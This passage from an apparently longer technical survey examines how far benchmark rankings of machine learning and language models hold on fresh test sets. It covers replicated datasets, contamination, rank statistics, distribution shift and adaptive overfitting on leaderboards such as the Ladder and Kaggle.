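Recht and colleagues also drew two other ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates. The set behind the results above had an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the original's 0.71, and the models averaged 11.8 points lower on it than on the original. They averaged only 3.2 points lower on a set with an average selection frequency of 0.85, and 2.1 points higher on a set of the pictures that workers had ticked most often, where the average was 0.93. The team had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, so a change in how easy the pictures were to recognise was enough to move average accuracy by about 14 points. On all three sets, the new scores still fell close to a straight line when plotted against the original scores.

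Models did much worse on the first set even though its selection frequencies matched the original's. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the drop to noise in those frequencies. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so the measured frequency was too high for some pictures and too low for others.

They compare the problem to matching two piles of coins. Coins in pile A always land heads, and coins in pile B are ordinary. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the few from pile B that landed heads every time. Their records match those of the coins in pile A, but in further flips they will land heads only half the time. The new candidates from Flickr resembled pile B because they were raw search results, while ImageNet's pictures had already passed one round of selection. A high selection frequency was therefore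 more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet one.

To test this, Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers to judge each picture. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the replacements, so the replacements were harder to recognise. Correcting for this difference reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. When the team repeated the selection on the earlier data with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noise was the cause.

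The correction also lowered the ImageNet slope in their analysis from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. With the corrected figures, a one-point gain on the original test set corresponds to a gain of about one point on the new one, so inflation is about even across the models, as the conditional argument requires. But the slope is no longer clearly above 1, which had provided extra reassurance. The remaining 3.6-point gap could be adaptive overfitting, a real difference between the images, or bias that the correction missed.

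### Lost digits and new reading questions

MNIST comes closest to having a test set held in reserve. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) recreated the lost digits from the government collection used to build MNIST, after working out how the creators had cropped, centred and resized each digit. To check their method, they also recreated the 10,000 published digits. LeNet-5, an early neural network, had an error rate of 0.82% on the published digits and 0.81% on the recreated versions.

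LeNet-5's error rate was 1.08% on the lost digits. Other models' error rates were between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points higher on the lost digits than on the published ones, and the models' order hardly changed. The best model had the lowest error rate on both sets, with 0.24% on the published digits and 0.32% on the lost ones. Two newer networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, swapped places. VGG-11 had the lower error rate on the published digits (0.37% against 0.41%) but the higher one on the lost digits (0.53% against 0.51%), though both differences are well within the margin of error. Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable order to the models being compared on the same digits.

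Since both sets of digits came from one batch, the distribution gap should be very small, and much of the rise in errors may be due to adaptive overfitting. This isn't certain, because the creators did not split the batch at random. Just 48 Census Bureau employees wrote half of the published test digits.

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to language. The researchers ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on four new test sets. For the first, crowdworkers wrote questions about other Wikipedia articles from the same list that SQuAD had used, as those articles stood when SQuAD came out in 2016. For the other three, the researchers applied the same procedure to newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews, so that only the source of the text changed. They also answered about 1,000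 questions from each set themselves. The scores are F1 scores, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of the text | Questions | Average drop for models | Fitted slope | Average drop for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 1.19 | 2.9 |
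| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 1.36 | 3.0 |

Miller and colleagues find no evidence of adaptive overfitting, although the Wikipedia slope is slightly below 1, as it would be with overfitting. The top model, XLNet, lost 2.7 points, while a much older one, BiDAF, lost only 0.7. But the researchers also lost 2.7 points without having adapted to the old test at all, so the new questions may be a little harder for anyone near the top of the scale.

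Most models moved only a few places. On the new Wikipedia questions, XLNet stayed first, a variant of it fell from second to fourth, and the biggest move among the seven models the paper highlights was from 62nd to 71st. On Amazon reviews, the variant stayed second but XLNet fell from first to fifth, so a developer who had picked the top model on SQuAD to answer questions about product reviews would have missed four better ones.

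Comparing scores on two test sets can detect models that were trained on the answers to one of them. SQuAD has a public development set and a hidden test set, and Miller and colleagues plotted models' scores on one against their scores on the other. Three models were outliers, and all three had been trained on the development set.

### A fresh copy of a school arithmetic test

With language models, a fresh test set can reveal contamination as well as adaptive overfitting, because newly written questions cannot be in older training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to GSM8k, a popular set of school math word problems. The researchers' employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modeled on GSM8k.

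The writers each saw three GSM8k problems and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. This check cut the 2,108 drafts to 1,419. The team then removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8k's.

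People who tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Zhang and colleagues also compared the scores of language models trained before GSM8k existed, but this check was weak because the models solved so few problems. The largest version of GPT-2, for instance, solved less than 1% of either set, so its scores could hardly have shown a difference in difficulty.

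The drop differed by model family. Nearly every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8 points, from 43.7% to 35.7%. The scores of the leading models of the time hardly changed. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9%, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 82.4%.

Inflation was therefore uneven, and it changed the order of some models. Math-Shepherd, a small model based on one of Mistral's, beat Claude 3 Opus on GSM8k by 82.6% to 80.2%, but lost to it on GSM1k by 75.4% to 82.4%. Math-Shepherd's GSM8k score was inflated by 9.4 points relative to Claude 3 Opus's, which was more than its 7-point deficit on GSM1k. Among the 15 models that scored at least 80% on GSM8k, Math-Shepherd ranked 12th and Claude 3 Opus last on that test, and they swapped places on GSM1k.

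Those 15 models form 105 pairs. In the published scores, nine pairs changed order on GSM1k and one tied, for a Kendall's tau of 0.82. Three of the nine included Math-Shepherd. In most of the nine, the leading model was ahead by only a point or two on GSM8k, so chance could explain several of the reversals. Scores across all the models tested ranged from about 1% to 93%, so most pairs were too far apart to change order.

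The drop for a single model also depends on the prompt. With a different prompt, a mathematics model from DeepSeek scored 76.0% on GSM8k instead of 18.7%, probably because more of its answers were in a format that the scoring program could read. Its score on the new problems went from 3 points above its GSM8k score to 6.4 points below it. The overall pattern across model families was similar with both prompts.

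Memorised questions explain only part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k's questions tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but showed little sign of having memorised the questions, so its developers may have trained it on similar material.

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard for a fresh copy. They wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and accepted the set only after it passed four statistical tests of similarity. In one, people tried to pick the new question out of three and were right 31% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In another, three models from before TruthfulQA's release each had to score about the same on both sets. The team gave these weak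 models worked examples and other help to make the comparison more informative than GSM1k's test with GPT-2. The margin of error was still 7 or 8 points for two of the three models, so the new questions could have been somewhat harder or easier.

Scores on the public questions were inflated by as much as 16 points among 20 newer models. The inflation was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B would therefore rank in the same order without the inflation only if GPT-3.5 led by more than 4.6 points on the public questions, or if Mistral 7B was already ahead.

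*MMLU-CF* (2024) introduced a contamination-free counterpart to MMLU, and the three models compared here kept the same ranking on it. GPT-4o fell from 88.0% to 73.4%, GPT-4-Turbo from 86.5% to 70.4%, and GPT-4o-mini from 81.8% to 65.5%. The drops are within two points of each other, so harder questions could explain most of them. All three models also came from OpenAI, and results on GSM1k suggest that score inflation is more likely to differ between developers than between models from the same developer.

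### Tests newer than the models

Writing new questions by hand to match a benchmark is expensive, and they must be kept secret to remain a fresh test. It is cheaper to use material that people publish regularly anyway, such as competition problems. A new competition is a fresh test for every model that finished training before it took place.

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran more than 50 models on seven mathematics competitions from 2025, typically testing the models available at the time within hours or days of each event. They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the same competition. Because one year's problems may be harder than another's, they used the human contestants' results as a yardstick. A score in the top 1% of contestants in 2024 should correspond to a score in the top 1% in 2025.

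By this standard, many models scored 10 to 20 points too high on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition with numerical answers. QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points too high, which put it ahead of models that scored 20 points higher on new problems. The discrepancy was much smaller on the less prominent Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

Most comparisons between old and new problems lack such a measure of difficulty, so a difference in difficulty can look like contamination. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but 36.7% on those from 2025. The model finished its reasoning on 62% of the old problems but on only 11 of the 30 new ones, and it got all 11 right. The paper therefore attributes the drop mainly to harder problems. Memorisation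 probably helped a little on the old problems, because when the model didn't finish its reasoning, it was still right 6.6% of the time on those and never on the new ones.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared three models' proofs for problems from before and after each model's training cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on the older problems. All three models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but results for two other olympiads were mixed or reversed. Only 29 problems were new to all three models, which is too few to show whether a ranking based on older problems would hold for new ones.

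Date-limited tests also go out of date quickly. *Seirênes* (2026) tests a training method on several models. AIME 2025 is newer than one of them, from September 2024, but older than the others, from August 2025, so the paper adds the 2026 editions of AIME and HMMT. *USA* (2026), which also proposes a training method, uses all 33 problems from HMMT's February 2026 competition. LiveCodeBench sorts problems from coding contest sites by publication date. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) uses the LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025, which are fresh only for models trained before then. All three papers use dates to guard against contamination, not to check whether an older ranking still holds.

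Even a new competition can contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found close matches for eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, mostly the easier ones, and for one HMMT problem.

They also report that model rankings were similar across the 2025 competitions, with a Spearman's rho above 0.8 for AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, a competition run at Carnegie Mellon University. This is evidence that the ranking on one new competition predicts the ranking on another, but it doesn't show whether the AIME 2024 ranking held on AIME 2025. Many of the leading models also came out after the competitions. GPT-5, which had the highest average, was released in August 2025, about six months after AIME.

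A model's rank can still differ a lot between competitions with a correlation of that size. Among the 12 leading models, GLM 4.5 ranked second on AIME and ninth on CMIMC. Some of this difference is chance, because each competition has only 30 or 40 problems. Even after averaging over the competitions, Balunovic and colleagues could only narrow Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank to between 11th and 17th.

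## Comparing the order of models on two tests

Suppose that 20 trained models take a benchmark and then a second test, with no retraining in between. The two rankings agree, except that the top four models come out in reverse order on the second test. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and the reversal affects only the six pairs among the top four, so Kendall's tau is

tau = (184 − 6) / 190 = 0.94

The benchmark's leader is only fourth best on the second test, even though Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.98, which most people would call a preserved ranking. For someone choosing among the benchmark's top four models, the reverse of its order would have been a better guide to the second test.

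Tau gives every pair the same weight. It would still be 0.94 if the bottom four models had reversed instead of the top four, and then the benchmark's top model would also have been the best on the target. Tau also depends on how many weaker models are in the comparison. For the top ten models alone it is 0.73, and for the top four alone it is −1, although no model's score has changed. It therefore helps to know how similarly the two tests rank the leading models, and how many points the benchmark's top model falls short of the best score on the target. That shortfall can be tiny. The top model on ImageNet came third on the rebuilt test set, but was less than 0.1 points behind the winner.

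### Leads too small to rank

The four leaders may also have been too close to rank. If they scored 88.0, 87.7, 87.4 and 87.1 on 1,000 questions, only nine questions separate the first from the fourth. Four equally good models could rank in any of 24 orders on the second test, and an exact reversal is as likely as any other order.

How large a lead has to be depends on how often the two models disagree. Let b be the number of questions that only the first model gets right, c the number that only the second gets right, and n the length of the test. The lead is (b − c)/n, and its standard error, the typical size of chance variation, is

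√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 60, c = 40 and n = 1,000, the lead is 2 points and the standard error is 1 point, so the lead just passes the usual threshold of two standard errors. With b = 160 and c = 140, the lead is the same but the standard error is 1.7 points, so a lead of a given size is easier to detect between models that make similar mistakes.

If two models swap places between tests, the reversal is good evidence against a benchmark only if the lead on each test is larger than chance would explain. One can count closer pairs as ties and use tau-b, a version of tau that allows for ties. If the top four models tie on both tests, tau-b for the 20 models is 1. However, almost every pair would tie on a very short test, so it could provide little evidence against any benchmark. The number of pairs that the tests could separate therefore matters too.

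Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models must score for a short test to rank them correctly. They cut four language model benchmarks down to between 10 and 1,000 questions and checked how often the short version put two models in the same order as the full one. They reported the smallest difference between two models' scores on the full benchmark at which the orders agreed at least 80% of the time. This standard is lenient, since it allows the short version to put up to one pair in five in the wrong order.

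On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, one popular method of choosing a subset of the questions could rank two models only if their scores were at least 16 points apart with 10 questions, 4 points apart with 100 and 1 point apart with 1,000. With 10 questions, the best method needed a gap of 6 points. With about 250 or more questions, choosing them at random worked about as well as the specialised methods, and a gap of 2 points was enough.

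The same study shows that a rank correlation depends on how widely the models' scores vary. With 10 questions, the best method had a tau of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on the science benchmark GPQA, yet the smallest score gap at which it could rank two models was 6 points on both. The wider range of scores on the full BIG-Bench Hard (25% to 75%, compared with 21% to 45% on the full GPQA) probably explains much of the difference in tau.

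A buyer or developer usually compares models of similar size. Yauney and colleagues therefore looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In 51% of pairs, the two models scored at most 5 points apart, too close for any 25-question version of the benchmark to rank them reliably. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably rank the 21% of pairs within 2 points of each other. The short versions took their questions from the full benchmark, so scores on a test built from different data should be harder to predict.

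### How many models, and how independent

The correlation also depends by chance on which models are included. For an ordinary correlation r, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, statisticians often convert r to z = arctanh(r), whose standard error is about 1/√(m − 3) for m models. A correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.98 with ten models, and from 0.85 to 0.93 with a hundred. To see how much tau varies, one can repeatedly draw models at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recompute tau each time.

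Both methods assume that the models are independent, but models seldom are. If the hundred models are ten variants of each of ten base models, the wider interval is closer to the truth. Variants share training data and often have similarly inflated scores, which is one reason they rank in the same order on both tests. That agreement is therefore weak evidence about how a model from another developer would rank. A simple remedy is to draw whole families at random instead of single models, or to keep one model per family and see whether the result changes.

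### Straight lines across datasets

On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests, the models kept nearly the same order and their scores fell close to a straight line. A line is more informative than an order because we can use it to predict how much of a gain on one test carries over to the other. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how common such lines are. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. They tested each model on new data from the same source as its training data and, without further training, on data from a different source.

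They plotted the accuracies on a *probit* scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the ends of the range, where a model has little room left to gain or lose points. In the earlier example of harder pictures, one network fell from 90% to 78% and another from 97.7% to 93.3%, which is a drop of half a unit on the probit scale in both cases.

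In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the second score that the line accounts for. A perfect fit has an R² of 1.

| First test | Second test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
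| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Pictures from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects, whose position the model estimates | The same with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | Cameras in new places, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
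| The same photographs | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of data from the original source usually moved it along the same line. So gains from these changes generally carried over to the second test at the usual rate.

Like tau, R² is higher when the models range from very weak to very strong, as they did here. Distance from the line is a better guide to whether two models with close scores might swap places. For shifts such as the one from ImageNet to its rebuilt test set, Miller and colleagues conjecture that models trained in the standard way on the original data lie within one percentage point of the line. If so, two such models can swap places only when their predicted scores are within two points of each other.

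The researchers also report clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, models look for breast cancer in tissue images, and the second test uses images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models that scored 95% on images from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

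Models trained on different data can also fall on different lines. On the wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed one line and models trained from scratch followed another. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without training on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy on its rebuilt test set than the usual line predicts. Even if each line fits its models perfectly, a model on the higher line can do better on the second test than a model on the lower line that scored better on the benchmark.

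### Why lines arise

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) derives the pattern from two conditions. The better model must correctly classify nearly every example that the weaker model gets right, and the shift between the two datasets must not be too large.

If three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every picture that a weaker one does, the pictures fall into four groups. The table gives each group's share of the pictures, and a model's score is the sum of the shares of the groups it gets right. The strong shift is an example from the paper, and the mild one is invented for comparison.

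| Pictures that… | Original test | Mild shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three models get right | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| only the better two get right | 10% | 12% | 40% |
| only the best gets right | 10% | 12% | 0% |
| no model gets right | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| **Scores of the three models** | **60, 70, 80** | **50, 62, 74** | **50, 90, 90** |

After the mild shift, the two middle groups have grown by the same factor, so the scores still lie on a straight line. After the strong shift, one middle group has quadrupled and the other has vanished, so they no longer do. But the weaker models still can't overtake the best one while it gets right everything they do. The models can therefore keep their order even when their scores no longer lie on a line, as long as their right answers still nest in this way on the target.

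In another example, the same three models make their mistakes independently. A shift about as large as the one between ImageNet and its rebuilt test set can then change the scores to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the weakest model ahead of the middle one.

Real image models are much closer to the nested case. Mania and Sra compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. The pictures that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong made up less than 9% of all pictures for every pair, and less than 5% for 76% of pairs. By the same reasoning, a new kind of model is less certain to fall on its predecessors' line if its mistakes differ from theirs.

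### When a better score goes with a worse result

Higher benchmark accuracy can also go with lower accuracy on the target. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten copies of a network that differed only in their random seed, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every copy, the versions that did better on the hospitals in the training data did worse on the new one.

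The pattern was clearer in a second set of models, which Teney and colleagues had trained to rely on different features of the images. As these models' accuracy on the original hospitals rose, their accuracy on the new hospital rose up to a point and then fell. But when the researchers plotted all ten copies on one chart and kept only the versions with ten passes of training, the decline disappeared. They argue that earlier studies missed it in the same way, by comparing many network designs that behave alike. They found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets, including one where models sort the abstracts of research papers by subject and are tested on papers from a different period.

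These results are mostly about versions of one model, so they are less useful for choosing between published designs. They matter a good deal to a developer who saves many versions during training and releases the one with the highest benchmark score.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes one way the relation can reverse. When some training labels are wrong, a model that fits every training example has to memorise the wrong labels, and it does so using details irrelevant to the task. These details do little harm on data from the same source, but they can change in the target data and cause errors.

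The researchers tested this on handwritten digits whose colour was a partial clue to the answer. When none or 15% of the labels were wrong, models that did better on the original data also did better on a test where colour was less informative. When 20% or 25% were wrong, the relation was negative. The researchers also trained more than 400 models on satellite pictures after making half the labels noisy. There, the relation was negative only for models that had memorised every label, and it stayed positive when training stopped earlier. In a simplified simulation with noisy labels, adding data raised accuracy on the original data but lowered it on the shifted data. Because the labels in these experiments were very noisy, the results show that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common.

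A strong positive correlation between models' scores on two tests may also mean that the second test fails to expose models that rely on misleading cues. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) work out when a change of data can reveal this reliance. Under those conditions, a strong positive correlation should not appear, but most of the leading datasets used to test for this reliance show one. The researchers conclude that such datasets are poor tests of whether a model has learned to ignore misleading cues.

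The collapsed-lung models that had learned to rely on chest drains, for example, could rank in exactly the same order at a second hospital if most of its patients with collapsed lungs also had drains. That ranking would be useful to someone whose own patients had drains, but only a test on patients without drains would show how well the models detect collapsed lungs without that cue.

Even when models' scores on a benchmark and a second test correlate strongly, the order of the models can reverse on many of the second test's cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for the subset of a test on which models' scores had the lowest correlation with their benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.86 on 71,433 chest X-rays from a new source, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000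 of them.

It may seem impossible for three quarters of a test to contradict the whole, but three invented models show how it happens.

| Model | Benchmark | 750 common cases | 250 rarer cases | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 62% | 20% | 51.5% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 50% | 57.5% |
| C | 90% | 58% | 80% | 63.5% |

Model C is the worst on the common cases, but its lead on the rarer ones is so large that it comes first overall.

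An algorithm that looks for reversals is likely to find some by chance, so the researchers chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlation on others. They found strong positive correlations on random subsets and weak ones on the questions that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversals. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower ranged from 6% of a test that uses sketches of objects to about three quarters of the X-rays.

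It is less clear what the X-rays in the subset have in common. One group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of them, compared with 61% of the full set. A hospital could not use such a small difference to predict which of its patients the ranking would fail for, so it would have to compare the models on each patient group separately.

### Rankings that combine many tasks

Zhang and Hardt (2024) develop the comparison between multi-task leaderboards and elections in detail in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. Some leaderboards rank models by how often they beat other models across the tasks. In the paper's example with nine tasks, models 1 and 2 tie for first place until a fourth model is added.

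| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Before model 4 is added, models 1 and 2 each win ten comparisons and model 3 wins seven. Model 4 loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six. Model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16, although the order of the original three models has not changed on any task. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that no method of combining rankings can always avoid such effects while meeting a few other basic fairness requirements.

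Leaderboards that average scores have a similar weakness. Suppose model X leads model Y by 10 points on one task and trails by 8 on another, so X has the higher average. If someone replaces half the labels on the first task with random ones, both models' scores there move towards chance and X's lead shrinks to about 5 points. X is still better on that task, but Y now has the higher average.

Zhang and Hardt took seven leaderboards that average scores across tasks and searched for the mix of original and random labels in each task that would change the overall ranking most. The more the order of models differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking could change (correlation 0.96). They could reverse the order of 11% of model pairs on GLUE, whose language tasks are fairly similar, and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six very different tests. These are worst cases, in which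 some tasks kept as few as 1% of their original labels. When every task had to keep at least half, they could still reverse 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and one model moved almost half the length of the table.

For leaderboards based on wins, the researchers ranked only the top fifth of models and then added weaker ones. The correlation with task diversity was weaker, at 0.61. On more than half of the 11 leaderboards, though, adding certain weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the ranking. Two combined leaderboards can therefore disagree just because they weight their tasks differently or include different models. Comparing the same models task by task avoids both problems.

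## Judging how much repeated testing distorts results

After years of repeated testing on the same ImageNet pictures, models still ranked in nearly the same order on new ones. In statistical theory, adaptive overfitting can distort results much more than this. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes one practice that risks it, tuning a model's settings on the test set, as common. The harm depends less on how many times developers test than on how they use the results.

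### Two rates of error

Suppose a developer chooses k models before seeing any scores, then tests them all on the same n items. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured accuracy is wrong by more than ε to 2 × exp(−2ε²n). For k models, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large:

P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

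Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of error that holds for all k models at once, with 95% confidence:

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 10,000 test items, the margin of error is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. For k models and n test items, the margin is roughly proportional to √(log k / n), so testing many models distorts the results little if the developer chose them in advance.

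Repeated testing can distort results more when a developer builds later models from earlier scores. For example, a developer who knows nothing about the subject could submit 1,000 sets of coin-toss answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set has a true accuracy of 50%, but luck typically moves its score about half a percentage point up or down. The developer then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that all 1,000 sets are slightly better than chance on this test, and answers each question by majority vote. The vote combines these small advantages, so the final entry scores about 60%, although it would still get 50% on new questions. The luckiest of the 1,000 original sets would score only about 51.6%.

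Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that a simple strategy of this kind can inflate a score by as much as √(k/n), up to a constant factor. For k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, √(k/n) is about 32 points, compared with 2.6 points for √(log k / n). The coin-tossing developer gains about a third of the 32 points.

The formula for models chosen in advance can still cover this case, but it must count every model the developer might have built. Each score can take n + 1 values, and each value may lead to a different next model. Over k rounds, a developer who follows a fixed strategy could therefore arrive at up to (n + 1)^(k−1) different models. The logarithm of that number is roughly k × log n, so the margin grows like √(k/n), apart from a factor that depends on log n. A leaderboard can therefore limit overfitting by limiting how many different models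 its feedback could lead to.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that does this. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the hidden answers.
2. If it is lower than the best published error rate by more than one step, publish it, rounded to the nearest step.
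3. Otherwise, publish the old best rate again.

If the published error rate is 20%, a submission with an error rate of 19.4% does not change it, but one with 18.7% lowers it to 19%. The coin-tossing developer would learn almost nothing from this leaderboard, because most of the random sets have error rates within a point of each other.

With a one-point step, the published rate can improve at most about 100 times, however many models people submit. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that, with a suitable step size, the error in the best published score is at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n. For n = 10,000 items, that is about 12 points with k = 1,000 submissions and 13 with a million, up to constants. By comparison, √(k/n) reaches 100 points at 10,000 submissions. The guarantee holds against any strategy, but it covers only the best score so far, not every submission's score.

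Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. Under a deliberate attack, a standard leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's scores were only slightly biased. On real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same leaderboard as the standard method. This suggests that the protection has little downside, though that competition had shown little overfitting.

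### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The photo-quality competition took place on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part and a private part, normally at random. Competitors see their public score after each submission, but the private scores, which Kaggle reveals only at the end, decide the winner. When the split is random, distribution shift can't explain a difference between the two scores, as it could with the rebuilt ImageNet test. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

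They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used accuracy as the metric. In all but one, submissions scored about the same on the public and private parts of the test set, even though the largest competition had 35,247 submissions. The top 10% of submissions should be the most closely adapted to the public part, but in the four largest competitions, the public and private scores of these submissions differed by at most about one point. Public scores were higher in the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, while private scores were higher in a speech recognition competition.

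Some overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often chance alone would produce each gap, and found more large gaps than expected in most of these four competitions. The excess was greatest among the top 10% of submissions and smallest among teams' first attempts, as one would expect from overfitting. However, many submissions were similar, so the same chance effect may have produced several of the large gaps.

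Five competitions had average gaps of more than two points. In one, the organisers had not properly randomised the data split. Another used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part had between 90 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the best submissions. But small test sets do make overfitting easier, and the researchers suggest a reasonable minimum of 10,000 items, far more than the 30 problems in an AIME competition.

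Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, cite the study in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) as evidence that public scores predict the private *ranking* well. But the study deliberately left out rank changes, because near-ties can change places by chance. It shows that inflation was too small to reverse large leads, though it could still reverse small ones.

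Kaggle's rules may also have limited overfitting. Kaggle restricts how often teams can submit, and competitors who overfit to the public part of the test data reduce their own chances of winning. A company that wants a good headline score has less reason to avoid overfitting.

Sculley and colleagues consider leakage a more serious problem than overfitting. Leakage is any flaw in the data that lets a model find the answers without doing the task. In a competition to detect extraterrestrial signals, for example, the organisers processed the files in order of their labels, so competitors could work out the answers from the timestamps left on the files. A private test set with the same flaw would not have exposed the problem.

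### Why the damage has been small

One explanation is that researchers behave rather like the Ladder. If they build on clear improvements and ignore small differences, they use much less of the information in the scores than the coin-tossing developer does.

Repeated testing also distorts results less when models resemble each other. A thousand copies of one model would all get the same score, so testing them would offer no more chances of a lucky result than testing one. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were typically both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. By the standard calculation, which ignores this similarity, a researcher could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 public test images and still have 95% confidence that every score was within one percentage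 point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity roughly quadruples the number of models.

This calculation applies to models chosen in advance. Mania and colleagues also prove a result for models that depend on earlier scores, but it requires all the models a developer might have built to be similar, and there are far too many to check.

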